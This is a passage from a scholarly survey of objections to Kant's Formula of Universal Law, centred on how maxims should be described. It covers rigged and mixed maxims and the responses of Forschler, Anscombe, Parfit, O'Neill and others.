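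An agent can easily word a maxim so that he could never be its victim. A man who resolves to kill Hildreth Milton Flitcraft out of hatred wills only that others who hate Flitcraft kill him too, which poses no threat to the man himself. Korsgaard's tired mother is likewise safe from a maxim of killing children who disturb one's sleep, because she is not a child. Kleingeld lists the mother's maxim among those that fail, but words it as killing those who disturb one's sleep, which would also endanger a noisy adult. Kleingeld's reading deals with violence only if something else has already excluded maxims worded to exempt the agent.

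It also ignores probability. Suppose a person might turn out to be any one of the six people in the trolley case. He is five times as likely to be on the track as on the bridge, so a law of pushing the heavy man improves his chances of living to pursue his ends. Kleingeld would say that he still wills a world in which others may kill him without his consent. But if he wills the law because it gives him the best chance of staying alive, it is hard to see how he is being inconsistent.

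### Harms that disappear when everyone acts

Some policies are dangerous only because other people have not adopted them. Forschler borrows his clearest case from the political theorist Russell Hardin. A driver resolves always to keep left in order to arrive safely. The maxim passes Kant's test because everyone would arrive safely if everyone kept left. But a driver who acted on it in France, where people drive on the right, would probably kill someone.

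Forschler says the same of absolute pacifism, the maxim of never using violence against another person, in order to promote peace. A world of pacifists would be peaceful, but a lone pacifist in our world may invite disaster. Many people admire pacifists and would not call this maxim wicked. The maxim in his third example is harder to admire. The agent divides the help that people need by the number of people who could give it, and gives exactly that share. Suppose a family needs a hundred meals to get through the winter and has ten neighbours who could cook them. If all ten follow the maxim, each cooks ten meals and the family survives. If nine of them do nothing, the tenth still cooks only ten meals and lets the family starve, even though she has plenty of food.

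Some Kantians have told Forschler that nobody has such maxims. They point out that the English keep to the left because it is the local convention, and keep to the right in France. He agrees, but says this only shows that common sense works better than Kant's formula. Others have denied that these are maxims, though they have the form that Kant requires.

Forschler's diagnosis is that Kant confused two kinds of universality. Kant began with the idea that if certain circumstances and aims justify one person's act, they must justify the same act by anyone else with those circumstances and aims. Philosophers now call this idea moral supervenience. It means that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Forschler writes W for "I will that" and Mx for "x follows maxim M". The Formula of Universal Law then asks whether I can will

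W(∀x)Mx

where x ranges over all the agents in one world. Supervenience requires instead

(∀x)W(Mx)

where x ranges over all possible agents in all possible worlds. In the first formula I will a single state of affairs, in which everybody follows M together. In the second I must be able to will, of each possible agent, that he follow M whatever the people around him are doing. I can will that all drivers keep to the left. It doesn't follow that I can will it of one driver on a road where everyone else keeps to the right.

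The same point applies to the agent's circumstances. He wants to know whether he may do A in circumstances C, but Kant's test assesses doing A in C when everyone else will copy him, a condition that hardly ever holds.

Forschler describes another kind of false positive, in which universal action makes the agent's ends harder to achieve but not impossible. A man rolls six dice every morning. If they all come up six, he will kill one person that day, provided he expects to gain by it. The chance of six sixes is 1 in 46,656, so he would roll them about once in 128 years. If everyone did this and always found a victim worth killing, each person would have nearly a one in three chance of being killed by a dice-roller within fifty years. Such a world would be dreadful, but people could still achieve many of their ends in it, and the man could still profit from his murder. His maxim therefore passes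 the test if a contradiction requires that some end become impossible.

Kleingeld could say that the man still wills that others kill him on certain mornings. But Forschler's point is more general, since we can replace the killing with a lie. Even Kant's false promise does not become strictly impossible. The lenders might all be extremely stupid, or cosmic rays might strike a lender's brain at the right moment and make him believe the borrower. We ignore these possibilities because they are so unlikely, so Kant's defenders were already relying on probabilities. The dice example is fanciful, but as Forschler says, many people do act for small gains in ways that slightly raise the risk of harm to a great many others.

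He would replace Kant's test with the question of whether I could rationally will that any other agents, few or many, follow my maxim, given how that would affect my chances of achieving my rational ends. On his view, willing that an end become less likely is irrational in the same way as willing that it become impossible, but less so. The dice maxim fails because every additional dice-roller makes me less safe. The left-hand driver fails because a few people driving on the left among many on the right would make me more likely to crash. The neighbour with the full larder fails because I might be the one who needs the meals when nobody else is cooking.

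This should also help with rigged maxims. Forschler quotes Korsgaard's remark that a person could find herself "in anybody's shoes" and thinks supervenience captures the idea. If so, the man who wants to rob Flitcraft must be able to will his maxim even for the case where he is the one lying in bed. Neither McCarty's replies nor Kleingeld's reading required that of him.

Forschler believes that his test can separate the tennis player from the free rider as well. Both can add a clause about what others are doing, but he says that people are more likely to get what they want when more of them choose the empty hours, and less likely when more of them free ride. This works if the fishers do not know how many will come to clean the lake, because each absence then adds to the risk that too few turn up. In Wieland's example, though, the free rider stays at home only while six hundred others are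 cleaning, so his absence does not put the lake at risk, and it isn't clear why his maxim should fail. The tennis player also still needs her clause under the new test. Forschler's requirement covers the case in which everyone acts on the maxim, so any maxim that fails Kant's test also fails his.

A drawback of the new test is that it relies on probabilities, which come in degrees, whereas a contradiction is either there or not. Most of what people do makes life slightly riskier for somebody. Even careful drivers add a little to other people's chance of a crash. Forschler must either say how much added risk is too much or weigh it against the benefits of letting people drive, as a consequentialist would. He accepts more readily than most Kantians would that his test may turn Kant's ethics into a form of consequentialism, and he doesn't pursue the question.

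The verdict still depends on how the driver words his maxim. Suppose one man drives from Dover to London on the maxim of keeping to the left, and another on the maxim of following the local convention. The first man's maxim fails Forschler's test and the second man's passes, although both men drive on the same side of the same road and arrive safely.

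## The view that the formula cannot choose its own descriptions

McCarty, Wieland and Forschler all look for better ways to word a maxim or to universalize it. Other critics think this search cannot succeed using the formula alone. In their view, we must already know which features of an act matter before we can write a maxim worth testing, and we cannot learn that from the formula.

### Anscombe's charge

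Anscombe makes this charge in two sentences of an essay about a different claim, that "moral obligation" lost its sense once people stopped believing in a divine law. She says that Kant felt so strongly about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything more than a lie, for example as a lie told in such-and-such circumstances. She then says that his rule is useless until somebody stipulates which descriptions count.

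O'Neill explains in *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014) that the formula cannot choose its own descriptions because it tests principles, and several principles can fit the same act, yet we want it to help us choose acts.

A Kantian might reply that any theory with rules has this problem. Anscombe would agree, since she makes the same objection to Mill. Mill held that an act must follow whatever principle of utility covers it, and that we should calculate consequences only when no principle covers the act or when several conflict. Anscombe objects that he overlooked other ways of describing murder and theft, and that almost any act that falls under one principle of utility falls under several. This does little to defend Kant, who has only the maxim to judge by, whereas Mill can still calculate consequences when his principles conflict.

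Another part of Anscombe's essay suggests that a Kantian could never finish listing the missing stipulations. A customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill. Normally, the customer then owes him money. But exceptional circumstances can always make a difference, and Anscombe argues that no theory can provide for all of them, because we can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the significance of the last one. If the grocer meant the potatoes as a present and the bill as a joke, the customer owes nothing. That could change again if the grocer was generous only because the customer had lied to him about being destitute. A list of the relevant descriptions of lying would run into the same difficulty.

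Even a well-described maxim can get the wrong verdict. Parfit (2004), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, imagines a German civilian during the Second World War whose maxim is to lie to the police whenever that could help Jews to escape. This is the sort of fuller description that Anscombe accused Kant of overlooking. But if all Germans had thought such lies permissible, the police might have stopped believing civilians, and then nobody could have saved anyone this way. The maxim fails for the same reason as the lying promise. Parfit points out that the two differ only in the purpose of the lies, which does not affect whether universal acceptance would make them ineffective. He concludes that Kant's first test, for contradictions in conception, tests for the wrong thing. His own versions of the formula depend only on what a person could rationally will.

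### Schumski's reply

Irina Schumski answered Anscombe in 2017. Hoesch and Sticker report in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (2021) that she denies we need a notion of moral relevance before we can apply Kant's formulas.

Schumski begins by conceding to the critics that the formula seems to need an account of moral sensibility, the capacity to notice what matters in a situation. But an account good enough to do the job would make the formula superfluous, since someone who had already noticed everything that mattered would learn nothing from the test. Schumski thinks that no account can avoid this as long as we assume that a principle is universal only if it holds for every instance of the type of act it mentions. On that assumption, a single justified lie would refute "Lying is wrong", and the Kantian would have to keep adding circumstances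 to the principle until no exceptions remained, which would require knowing in advance which circumstances matter.

Schumski rejects the assumption and proposes that we treat the formula itself as Kant's account of moral sensibility. We already accept general statements that have exceptions. "Cats have four legs" is true, although some cats have lost one. If moral principles were general in a similar way, "Lying is wrong" could still hold despite the German civilian's lie, and nobody would need to write the exception into the principle first. This would also fit Anscombe's example of the grocer, whose delivery and bill normally create a debt.

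Her reply usefully removes the demand for a complete description, but it helps less with the man at the pump, whose problem isn't about exceptions. He can choose among principles about arms, pumps, water tanks and poison, but he still has to know which of them is relevant to what he is doing.

The civilian and Kant's lying borrower also have to recognise that one of their lies is an exception and the other is not. To do so, they must know which difference between the lies matters, which was Anscombe's question. Schumski could answer that the formula directs their attention to it. That is plausible for the borrower, because when he imagines everyone borrowing as he does, he has to think about the lenders whose trust he is abusing. But the same exercise makes the civilian think about the trust of the police, when he ought to be thinking about the people in hiding. So the reply does not seem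 to solve the problem, because the agent still has to see the case correctly, even if he no longer has to settle the wording of his maxim first.

### Wood's move to another formula

Allen Wood observes that a person can describe his intentions accurately at many levels of detail, which implies that there may be no single correct maxim to test. He concludes that Kantians have been trying to derive duties from the wrong formula. In *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999), he complains that Kant's sympathisers put too much emphasis on the Formula of Universal Law, which he calls "only a stepping stone" to a more adequate statement of the moral principle later in the *Groundwork*.

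Wood replaces the universal law test with the Formula of Humanity and Kant's idea of a realm of ends, a community of rational beings whose ends form a unity that they pursue together. On his reading, Kantian ethics rests on the dignity and equal worth of rational beings, and we find our duties by asking what respect for that worth requires.

This helps with several of the earlier cases. The man at the pump has to ask how he is treating other people, which requires him to think about the household. The robber who plans to rob Flitcraft on August 21 gains nothing by including the date in his maxim, because Flitcraft is a person whatever the date.

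It also helps where the wording of the maxim is not the difficulty. Parfit describes a white hotel owner in the age of segregation who turns away black guests. The man can will that every hotel owner do the same, since every hotel owner around him already does, and that everyone believe it right. He has described his conduct accurately and has not worded his maxim to suit the universal law test. Yet he seems to pass it, though he could hardly claim to be treating the people he turns away as his equals.

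However, the Formula of Humanity does not free us from choosing descriptions. Korsgaard takes it to condemn deception because people cannot assent to what they don't know is happening. Parfit replies with a case in which you ask me whether a man called Grey committed a murder. He did, and if I tell you, you will be unable to hide what you know and he will kill you too. On Korsgaard's account, you could not agree to my lie if it is described as deceiving you, but you plainly would if it is described as saving your life by the only means available. Parfit says that only a technical obstacle prevents me from getting your consent, and that my lie would be as innocent as one told to arrange a surprise party. He seems right about the lie, but the Formula of Humanity permits it only if we choose the second description.

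Wood would probably not regard this as a defect. In *Kantian Ethics* (2008), he attacks the ambition to derive an answer to every moral question from precise principles. He gives the example of a woman whose son is wanted by the police, and who must choose between turning him in and hiding him and lying. If she has considered both what she owes her child and what she owes as a citizen, a friend might accept either decision. Wood thinks ethical theory should help her think better about such a choice, which may not have a single right answer. He has no reason to look for the stipulations Anscombe wanted, because some decisions depend on good judgment about circumstances that will never occur again.

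In the same book Wood warns philosophers against rejecting a general principle whenever they find a counterexample, because a principle may be basically right and still have exceptions in marginal cases. Defenders of the universal law test could use this warning against his example of the lie to Flitcraft, an extremely marginal case that he invented. But they could not use it against the examples of the tennis player or the tax evader, whose reasoning is common.

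### Too narrow and too broad

Parfit keeps the Formula of Universal Law but thinks Kant was wrong to apply it to maxims. Maxims can be very narrow or very broad, and he argues that the formula gives bad results in both cases.

Parfit's example of a narrow maxim comes from *On What Matters* (2011), though *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quoted it before the book was published. A man steals a wallet from a woman who is wearing a white dress, has a bowl of strawberries, and has just reached the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. His maxim is to act in precisely this way whenever he can. He could rationally will that everyone act on it, because anyone else is very unlikely ever to get the chance, so the theft passes Kant's test.

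*Formulating Maxims* proposes a rule against putting specifics such as names, dates and times into a maxim. This rule would exclude the lie to Flitcraft but not this theft, because the thief could replace Spinoza with any long book and still be safe from imitators. We also can't accuse him of inventing the maxim to pass the test, because Parfit supposes that he is a whimsical kleptomaniac who really acts on it.

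Many Kantians would say that this is too specific to be a maxim. Kant's own examples include increasing one's wealth by every safe means and letting no insult pass unavenged, policies that a person could follow for years. Parfit then turns to a man he calls the Egoist, whose only policy is to do whatever would be best for himself. The Egoist could not rationally will that everyone follow this policy, because he would suffer from the egoism of others. If it is wrong to act on a maxim that one cannot will as a law, he acts wrongly whenever he acts on this one. That is the right result when he steals, but he also acts on it when he pays a debt to protect his reputation or puts on a warm coat, so the principle would wrongly condemn those acts too.

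Parfit also applies the argument to Kant himself, whose maxim was never to lie. Parfit thinks that Kant could not rationally have willed that nobody ever lie, even to stop a murderer from finding his victim. If so, the formula implies that Kant acted wrongly whenever he followed this maxim by telling somebody the truth.

Parfit calls such policies mixed maxims, because acting on them is sometimes wrong and sometimes right. He rejects Kant's assumption that if we cannot will that everyone always act on a maxim, nobody should ever act on it. Even if a maxim fails that test, he argues, acting on it may sometimes be right.

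Hoesch and Sticker defend Kant against much of this criticism, but they too think that a Kantian cannot avoid the problem by insisting on very general maxims. Their example is "Keep your promises to friends". Suppose a man has promised to lend a friend money for a luxury, but he also owes money to someone in need and cannot afford both. If his maxim holds no matter what, he must make the loan, but he could not will that as a law, since he might one day be the unpaid creditor. If it holds only when nothing else of moral importance is at stake, it doesn't apply here, because the debt is at stake too.

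### Parfit's revised formula

Parfit proposes leaving policies out of the formula. In his 2004 text, whether an act is wrong depends on what the person is intentionally doing. The description of what she is doing must include what she intends to achieve and any other morally relevant effects she foresees. Under this revised formula, an act is wrong unless we could rationally will that everyone do what we would be intentionally doing.

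Parfit later made a second change, asking what everyone could rationally will rather than what the agent could. The hotel owner can will a world in which hotels exclude black people, since he will never be excluded himself. In the final version, an act is wrong unless some principle permits acts of that kind and everyone could rationally will its universal acceptance. In *Responses*, Parfit remarks that Kant seems to have thought the second change would make no difference. He compares giving up policies to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew.

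The revised formula handles the awkward cases well. The relevant description of the wallet theft may be that the man is stealing from someone no richer than himself, merely for his own amusement, which does not mention the strawberries. When the Egoist pays his debt, the relevant description is that he is paying what he owes. If the pumper knows the water is poisonous but says he doesn't care, the description of his act must include the poisoning, because he foresees it.

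Parfit's formula now depends on which descriptions of an act count as "relevant". *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* finds something "dialectically fishy" in this. Parfit does not allow us to say that nobody could will universal lying *because* lying is wrong, since the formula is supposed to explain why acts are wrong. But he relies on a prior judgment that the theft is relevant and the colour of the dress is not, and the formula does not supply that judgment. Anscombe said that Kant's rule needed stipulations about relevant descriptions. Parfit builds this requirement into his formula, but the formula does not specify the stipulations.

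Parfit also has trouble saying how much of the agent's purpose to include. The description is supposed to cover what the agent intends her act to achieve. Yet when the Egoist saves someone's life only to get a reward, Parfit calls that underlying aim irrelevant, though the reward is surely one of the things the Egoist intends to achieve. Perhaps Parfit means to include the immediate aim and leave out the ultimate one, but in the pump case each aim leads to the next, and he would need to say where to stop.

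### The gangster and the medicine

Barbara Herman thinks Parfit loses something important when he gives up maxims. In her reply, she describes a gangster who has a moral conversion. As Hoesch and Sticker retell the case, he feels remorse for what he did, for the person he was, and for things he could easily have done to people but happened not to do. Herman argues that a theory focused on acts, like Parfit's, cannot account for remorse about acts that never took place.

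Hoesch and Sticker use a similar thought to answer the objection about the warm coat. Parfit had considered replying on Kant's behalf that what the Egoist does is permissible but his *doing of it* is wrong, because of the maxim he acts on. Parfit thought this was obviously false of a man who puts on warmer clothes or takes some medicine. Hoesch and Sticker imagine that the Egoist is about to take medicine for a cold when somebody comes in and says that a dying person needs all that is left. His maxim is to do whatever is best for himself, so he takes it anyway. They hold that even if nobody were dying and nobody came in, there would still be something wrong with the way he acts, because he is disposed to let another person die for the sake of his cold.

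They say the same about a man who jumps into a dangerous river to save a child because he hopes for a reward. The risk is so great that he has no duty to jump, and Parfit sees nothing wrong in what he does. But his maxim is to maximise his prospects of reward, and he would have thrown the child in if he had expected a reward for that. He need not give up the maxim, and the child might drown if he did. He only has to limit it to seeking rewards in ways that violate nobody's rights.

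Hoesch and Sticker argue that, on the narrow descriptions Parfit prefers, the man who jumped in for the reward would have the same maxim as a saint who jumped in out of duty, since both chose the same act in the same situation. Parfit could distinguish them by including the reward in the description, but he says to leave it out.

These cases show that policies deserve moral criticism, but not that every act done on a bad policy does. Hoesch and Sticker report Parfit's answer that a disposition shows only that a person would act wrongly in other circumstances, not that there is any fault in what he actually does. This seems right about the coat. A repentant Egoist might well be ashamed that he had been ready to let somebody die, but it would be odd for him to apologise for having kept warm. Parfit would still need something besides his revised formula to condemn the Egoist's character, since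 the formula assesses only acts.

Hoesch and Sticker consider a different version of the mixed maxims objection the most serious. Suppose a Kantian says that the formula is meant to judge only maxims, so it does not condemn the Egoist for paying his debt. If the same bad policy can lead a man to pay one creditor and cheat another, we cannot tell which act is wrong just by knowing that the policy is bad. O'Neill sometimes suggests that the rightness of acts is secondary for Kant. But Kant often judges acts, and a drowning child needs to be rescued whatever the rescuer's policy.

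Hoesch and Sticker reply that an act is permissible if it fits at least one permissible maxim, and they limit what such a maxim may mention. In *Obligatory Actions, Obligatory Maxims*, Kahn (2020) argues that recent replies to Parfit fail and proposes a new way to use the formula to judge particular acts, types of act and maxims.

The defence of maxims also depends on knowing which policy a person has. Parfit stipulates that the Egoist's only policy is to do what is best for himself, so we know what he would do if someone else needed the medicine. But we would have to guess whether a real man taking medicine for a cold would give it up for a dying neighbour, and he might not know either. Kant held that we can never be certain which maxim a person has acted on.

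## The view that only the agent's actual maxim counts

O'Neill thinks that Kant had already answered Anscombe, once her tutor at Oxford. In the first edition of *Acting on Principle* (1975), she argued that Kant asks us to test only the principle on which the agent acts or proposes to act, not every principle that fits the act. Timmons quotes her conclusion that the Categorical Imperative "incorporates a solution to the problem of relevant descriptions". In her introduction to the second edition, O'Neill recalls that Anscombe's work on act descriptions influenced her deeply, though she rejected Anscombe's conclusion that principles cannot guide action.

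A case from Milkman's *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (1979) helps to show what O'Neill's solution adds. A student's future depends on an exam. His best friend has stolen a copy of the exam for him and will be terribly hurt if he doesn't use it. Using it would be cheating, but it would also spare his friend's feelings. Milkman directs the case against the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that we must be willing to prescribe our moral judgments for everyone in a similar position. Hare gives the student no way to choose between a judgment about cheating and a judgment about friendship. On O'Neill's view, the student must test the principle he is really acting on. If he would have used a stolen exam from anybody, he is cheating in order to pass, and his friend's feelings are not part of his maxim.

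Korsgaard's requirement that a maxim state the agent's reason supports this view. A detail that plays no part in his reason does not belong in his maxim, even if it is true. A rigged maxim is therefore not eligible for the test, because nobody acts on it.

### Would he still lie on Wednesday?

To find out which details belong in a maxim, we can ask what the agent would do if one of them changed. Suppose that Kant's borrower gives his maxim as "When I am short of money on a Tuesday and meet a lender with a grey beard, I will promise falsely to repay, to get the money." He would still lie on Wednesday if he still needed the money, and he would lie to a clean-shaven lender too. Since neither detail affects what he does, neither belongs in his maxim, and without them it is the maxim that Kant condemned. The same reasoning applies to the lie to Flitcraft, unless the liar has some reason to lie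 to him and nobody else.

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, imagines a man who kills his neighbour for playing the piano loudly at night. His alleged maxim covers only pianists who trained as accountants, live in south-facing flats on the third storey and are 181.223904 cm tall. Pruss says it is hard to see how a sane person could have this maxim, since the neighbour's height has nothing to do with the reason for killing him. He adds that if we could choose our maxims at will, any act would pass once we described it specifically enough. The killer would hardly spare a pianist who was a centimetre taller, so the height is not part of his actual maxim. The noise is part of it, however, and it is hard to show by Korsgaard's test that a maxim of killing people who keep one awake is wrong. We can therefore find out which maxim to test by asking whether the agent would act differently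 if a detail changed, but the test may still give the wrong result for that maxim.

It may also remove too much. The borrower would presumably still have promised to repay if he had been able to, since he needed a loan and promising was the way to get one. By the reasoning that removed Tuesday, his inability to repay should also come out of the maxim. That leaves "When I am short of money, I will promise to repay, to get a loan", which honest borrowers also act on.

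A defender could say that the borrower's inability to repay belongs in his maxim because he knows about it when he decides to promise. But he may also know that it is Tuesday, and that does not belong in his maxim. The defender's argument works better for a swindler who planned from the start to keep the money, because his plan requires a promise that he will not keep. Kant's borrower is merely desperate and might gladly repay if he could. We want to keep his inability to repay in the maxim because it makes his promise a lie, and lies matter morally. But the universal law test was meant to work without that knowledge. Cholbi's rule about relevant details relies on the same test, which is how Wieland's slaveholder could leave the slave out of his maxim.

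Sometimes the check cannot distinguish two maxims. Korsgaard discusses a murderer who comes to your door, hides his purpose and asks where his intended victim is, but you have found out what he is planning. She argues that the universal law test allows you to lie, because your lie would work even if everyone lied to murderers. The murderer thinks you don't know he is a murderer, so he has no reason to expect a lie.

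Pruss replies that this is true only if your maxim is to lie to people you *believe* to be murderers. If your maxim is to lie to murderers, then under the corresponding law the murderer knows that people lie to murderers, knows that he is one, and will not believe you. You would behave the same way on either maxim, since you can set out to lie to a murderer only if you believe he is one, so changing the details of the case will not show which maxim is yours. Pruss instead appeals to how people reason. You think "this man is a murderer", not "I believe that this man is a murderer", so your maxim is about murderers, and it fails the test. He may be right about how people think, but it would be strange if your permission to save a life depended on it.

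### Deciding rightly

O'Neill accepts that her solution has a weakness, since the agent whose maxim we test may be ignorant, biased or self-deceived. She distinguishes contexts of action, in which a person is deciding what to do, from contexts of assessment, in which someone judges the act from an idealised point of view. A person who is deciding can do no better than act on a maxim he has vetted carefully. She concludes that we learn from Kant's theory "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right".

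Timmons explains the difference in terms of objective and subjective rightness. An act is objectively right if it is right whatever anyone believes about it. It is weakly subjectively right if the agent honestly believes that it is objectively right, and strongly subjectively right if that belief is also rational. Timmons thinks that on O'Neill's account the test can establish at most strong subjective rightness. O'Neill admits that this is less than theories of right action are usually meant to provide. She settled for it only after considering and rejecting several accounts of which descriptions are objectively relevant. Milkman objects that she has treated a theoretical problem as a practical one. The problem was to determine which features of an act bear on whether it is right, but she tells the agent how to proceed without knowing this.

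The case of the man at the pump shows how much O'Neill has given up. Suppose the man does not know the water is poisonous. His maxim is "When the tank is low, I will fill it, so that the household has water to drink." Everyone could act on that maxim, so it passes the test, even though the household dies. O'Neill can say that he decided rightly although what he did was terrible, and that seems correct. Pruss also proposes identifying a maxim by asking what would help the agent carry it out. Anyone who wanted to help this man supply drinking water would tell him about the poison.

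Anscombe's indifferent pumper knows about the poison and doesn't care. His maxim is "When the tank is low, I will fill it, to earn my wages," and he has not tailored it to pass the test. He would pump clean water just as readily, so the check removes the poison from his maxim, as it removed Tuesday. Knowing about the poison doesn't help him earn his wages either. Everyone with a job like his could fill tanks for pay, so his maxim passes too. If only the actual maxim counts, his decision is as right as that of the man who didn't know. But his maxim leaves out his victims precisely because he doesn't care about them.

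O'Neill could answer that the agent has not vetted his maxim carefully. Timmons notes that she sometimes says agents should do what they can to avoid ignorance, bias and self-deception, but he doubts that her view entitles her to say this. Agents need to worry about missing a fact only if it matters morally, which what happens in their nerves when they move an arm does not. To know which facts matter, they seem to need the account of moral relevance that O'Neill had given up on.

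A further difficulty arises even when we know exactly what the maxim is. Kahn (2014), in *The Interconnection of Willing and Believing in Kant's and Kantian Ethics*, argues that people with different beliefs can get different verdicts on the same maxim in the same circumstances. His example is Kant's maxim of ending one's life out of self-love when living longer promises more pain than pleasure. Someone who believes that the purpose of self-love is to further life will find a contradiction in a law by which self-love destroys life, but someone who believes that its purpose is to gain pleasure and avoid pain will not. For Kahn, what each person can will as a law depends partly on how that person thinks the world works, but it is still a matter of fact, so a person can't pass the test just by convincing himself that he has passed.

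One might reply that the test concerns what a person would *rationally* will, with any false beliefs corrected. If you want to go to the lounge because you think there is candy there, but someone has moved it to the copy room, then in a sense you really want to go to the copy room. Kahn calls this reply circular, because Kant's formula was supposed to be the criterion of rational willing. His objection seems too hasty, since we can correct a mistake about candy without any moral criterion, though it is much less clear how we would correct a mistake about the purpose of self-love.

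Kahn finds some support in Kant for a position like O'Neill's. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that once a person has acted in accordance with his conscience, nothing more can be required of him as far as guilt is concerned. Kant admits in the same passage that people can be mistaken about whether something is a duty. But in his lectures on ethics he says that nobody is guiltless if he is mistaken about natural obligations, because reason makes these known to everyone. If the duty not to poison people is one of them, the indifferent pumper cannot appeal to his conscience.

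### Knowing one's own maxim

Kant also doubts that we can know our own maxims. In the *Groundwork* he says that we like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have. The shopkeeper in his example never overcharges gullible customers. He may be honest on principle or to protect his reputation, and his prices would be the same either way. Kahn cites another passage, in which Kant says that people sometimes judge themselves innocent by standards that are too lenient.

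Self-deception is a difficulty for O'Neill because the person who runs the test has an interest in the result. Imagine a borrower who has persuaded himself that something will turn up before his loan falls due. He would sincerely say that his maxim is to borrow when he is short and repay when his luck changes. He has asked himself whether he would still borrow if he knew that he could never repay, and has answered no. But he did not repay his last four lenders, which suggests that he would. The check requires him to predict his own conduct, and he is badly placed to do so.

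Kant says that conscience cannot err, but Kahn takes this to mean only that a person cannot be mistaken about whether he has submitted his act to his own judgment. Kahn compares this function of conscience to the bell on a microwave. The optimistic borrower did submit his plan to his own judgment, but he described it incorrectly.

Kahn's most disturbing example is a speech in which Heinrich Himmler praised SS officers for carrying out mass killings while remaining "decent fellows". Kahn takes the speech to suggest that Himmler knew he was doing wrong, though Kahn doesn't claim to prove it. Himmler would have compared himself to a judge who must pass a harsh sentence, or a surgeon who hates the sight of blood. If Himmler was sincere, then on O'Neill's 1975 account he should have tested the maxim of a man doing a painful duty. If he was deceiving himself, his actual maxim was a different one,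 which he was in no position to identify.

### Maxims as underlying intentions

O'Neill later revised her account of maxims in *Consistency in action* (1985, reprinted in *Constructions of Reason*, 1989). Banham explains in *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* (2012) that she now treats maxims as the underlying principles by which people guide their more specific intentions. The borrower intends to see a particular lender on Tuesday and to wear his good coat. His maxim is to get money by deceiving someone, and it connects these two intentions. He need not have it in mind while choosing the coat, and he may not be able to state it if asked. We infer it by connecting his various actions, so his last four loans count as evidence.

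Banham says that on this account the critics' rigged maxims miss the point, because they describe specific policies and the test applies to the aim behind them. The account also handles the indifferent pumper better. His behavior elsewhere may show that his underlying principle is to do whatever he is paid for, no matter what happens to anyone else. This is close to the maxim of Kant's man who refuses to help. The pumper could hardly will his principle as a law, since he too drinks water that other people supply.

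However, he acts on the same principle when he pumps clean water, which is not wrong. This is the same objection as Parfit's about the Egoist's warm coat. According to Banham, O'Neill's test primarily concerns the moral worth of acting on a maxim, and judgments about outward acts are derivative. He counts this as an advantage because it ties the test to Kant's discussion of moral worth at the start of the *Groundwork*. Milkman had already criticised a similar move in the 1975 book. He argues that even if Kant's theory of moral worth can cope with the problem of relevant descriptions, this is no great achievement, because the problem is not serious there. Milkman seems to be right. We naturally look at the principle a man acted on when we ask whether he deserves credit, but someone deciding whether to stop him pumping needs to know whether the water is clean.

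Timmons also objects that maxims can be more or less general, and it isn't clear how to pick the right level. Suppose the borrower is a father with hungry children. He intends to lie to this lender because he intends to get money by deceit. He intends to do that because he intends to feed his children, and he intends to feed them because he intends to look after his family. Both the maxim of getting money by deceit and the maxim of looking after one's family underlie his lie, but the first fails the test and the second passes.

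When a reader asked Banham how general the maxim of deception is, he replied that in a maxim the agent aims to achieve a certain end by a certain means that he takes to be permissible. This would rule out "I will look after my family", which mentions no means. But the father's means is deceit under one description and borrowing under another, so he can still choose the description that passes the test. Birondo, in *Kantian Reasons for Reasons*, defends the related view that a maxim is the reason why a person's more immediate reasons move him. The father's immediate reason for lying is that the lender has money, and his maxim would explain why that moves him to lie. But we can then ask for the reason behind the maxim, so we still have to decide where to stop.

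### Sincere narrow maxims

Some people do act on very narrow principles. Parfit's kleptomaniac would have left the wallet alone if the woman had been on a different page of Spinoza, so the check removes no details from his maxim. On the 1975 account, we apply the universal law test to this maxim, and it passes. On the later account, we can look for an underlying principle, perhaps one of indulging his whims at other people's expense. That inference is reasonable if he has stolen on other whims.

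Other narrow maxims are less eccentric. Imagine a man who forces his younger brother to hand over his wages every Friday, so that he has money for the weekend. He has done it since they were boys, and his brother is afraid of him. He would never think of robbing anyone else, so the brother belongs in the maxim. If everyone took their younger brothers' wages, the man would lose nothing, because he is the eldest. McCarty's point that everyone would know the law doesn't help either, since the younger brother already knows that his wages will be taken.

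A more general maxim of robbing people weaker than oneself would fail on Korsgaard's reading, because the man's own money would not be secure. Korsgaard could say that the man must test this maxim, since he picks on his brother because his brother is weak and frightened. But he knows plenty of other weak and frightened people and leaves them alone, so his maxim is narrow if we go by what he would do. We could insist that his reason be general, which would make the maxim broad, but then it is no longer clear that he is acting on it.

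A person can also make a rigged maxim his own by deciding to stick to it. Suppose the borrower vows to lie only on Tuesdays, and on Wednesdays he goes hungry rather than lie. The day now affects what he does. Korsgaard could answer that the day is still no part of his reason for lying, only of his reason for not lying more often. That is a fair answer, but it relies on a judgment about his reasons that we can no longer reach by asking what he would do on Wednesday.

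### Acts not yet done

O'Neill returned to Anscombe's challenge in *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004), which became the first chapter of her book *From Principles to Practice* (2018). In this later work, she claims that practical judgement looks forward. While a person is still deciding, she has not yet acted, so there is no particular act whose many descriptions she has to sort through.

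O'Neill illustrates this with judges in *Past, Present and Future*, an essay for the Judicial Power Project. A judge reaching a verdict has a law and a case in front of her, and decides whether the law applies. When she passes sentence, she shapes something that has not happened yet. O'Neill thinks moral decisions are like passing sentence, because we try to produce an act that lives up to a principle rather than apply the principle to an existing act, and there is no algorithm for doing so.

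We also bring several principles to a decision at once. The review of *From Principles to Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses the book's example of someone who has to break bad news. She wants to be honest without destroying the other person's confidence, but she mustn't be so euphemistic that the message is lost. Each of these aims rules out some of the things she might say. Similarly, a man who is about to fill the tank should have a principle of not killing people as well as one of doing his job, and he cannot act on both with this water. Considering several principles together is better than testing one maxim by itself. It also makes Kant's doubts about self-knowledge less damaging, because a person can decide what to do next without being certain what principle she acted on yesterday.

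The idea that deciding means settling on principles and then living up to them is hard to combine with the 1975 solution, which excluded rigged maxims on the ground that an agent already has a maxim and cannot simply pick one. A borrower who vows to lie only on Tuesdays seems to be settling on a principle and living up to it. O'Neill could reply that he must also live up to his other principles, including honesty, but that reply works only if he has those principles.

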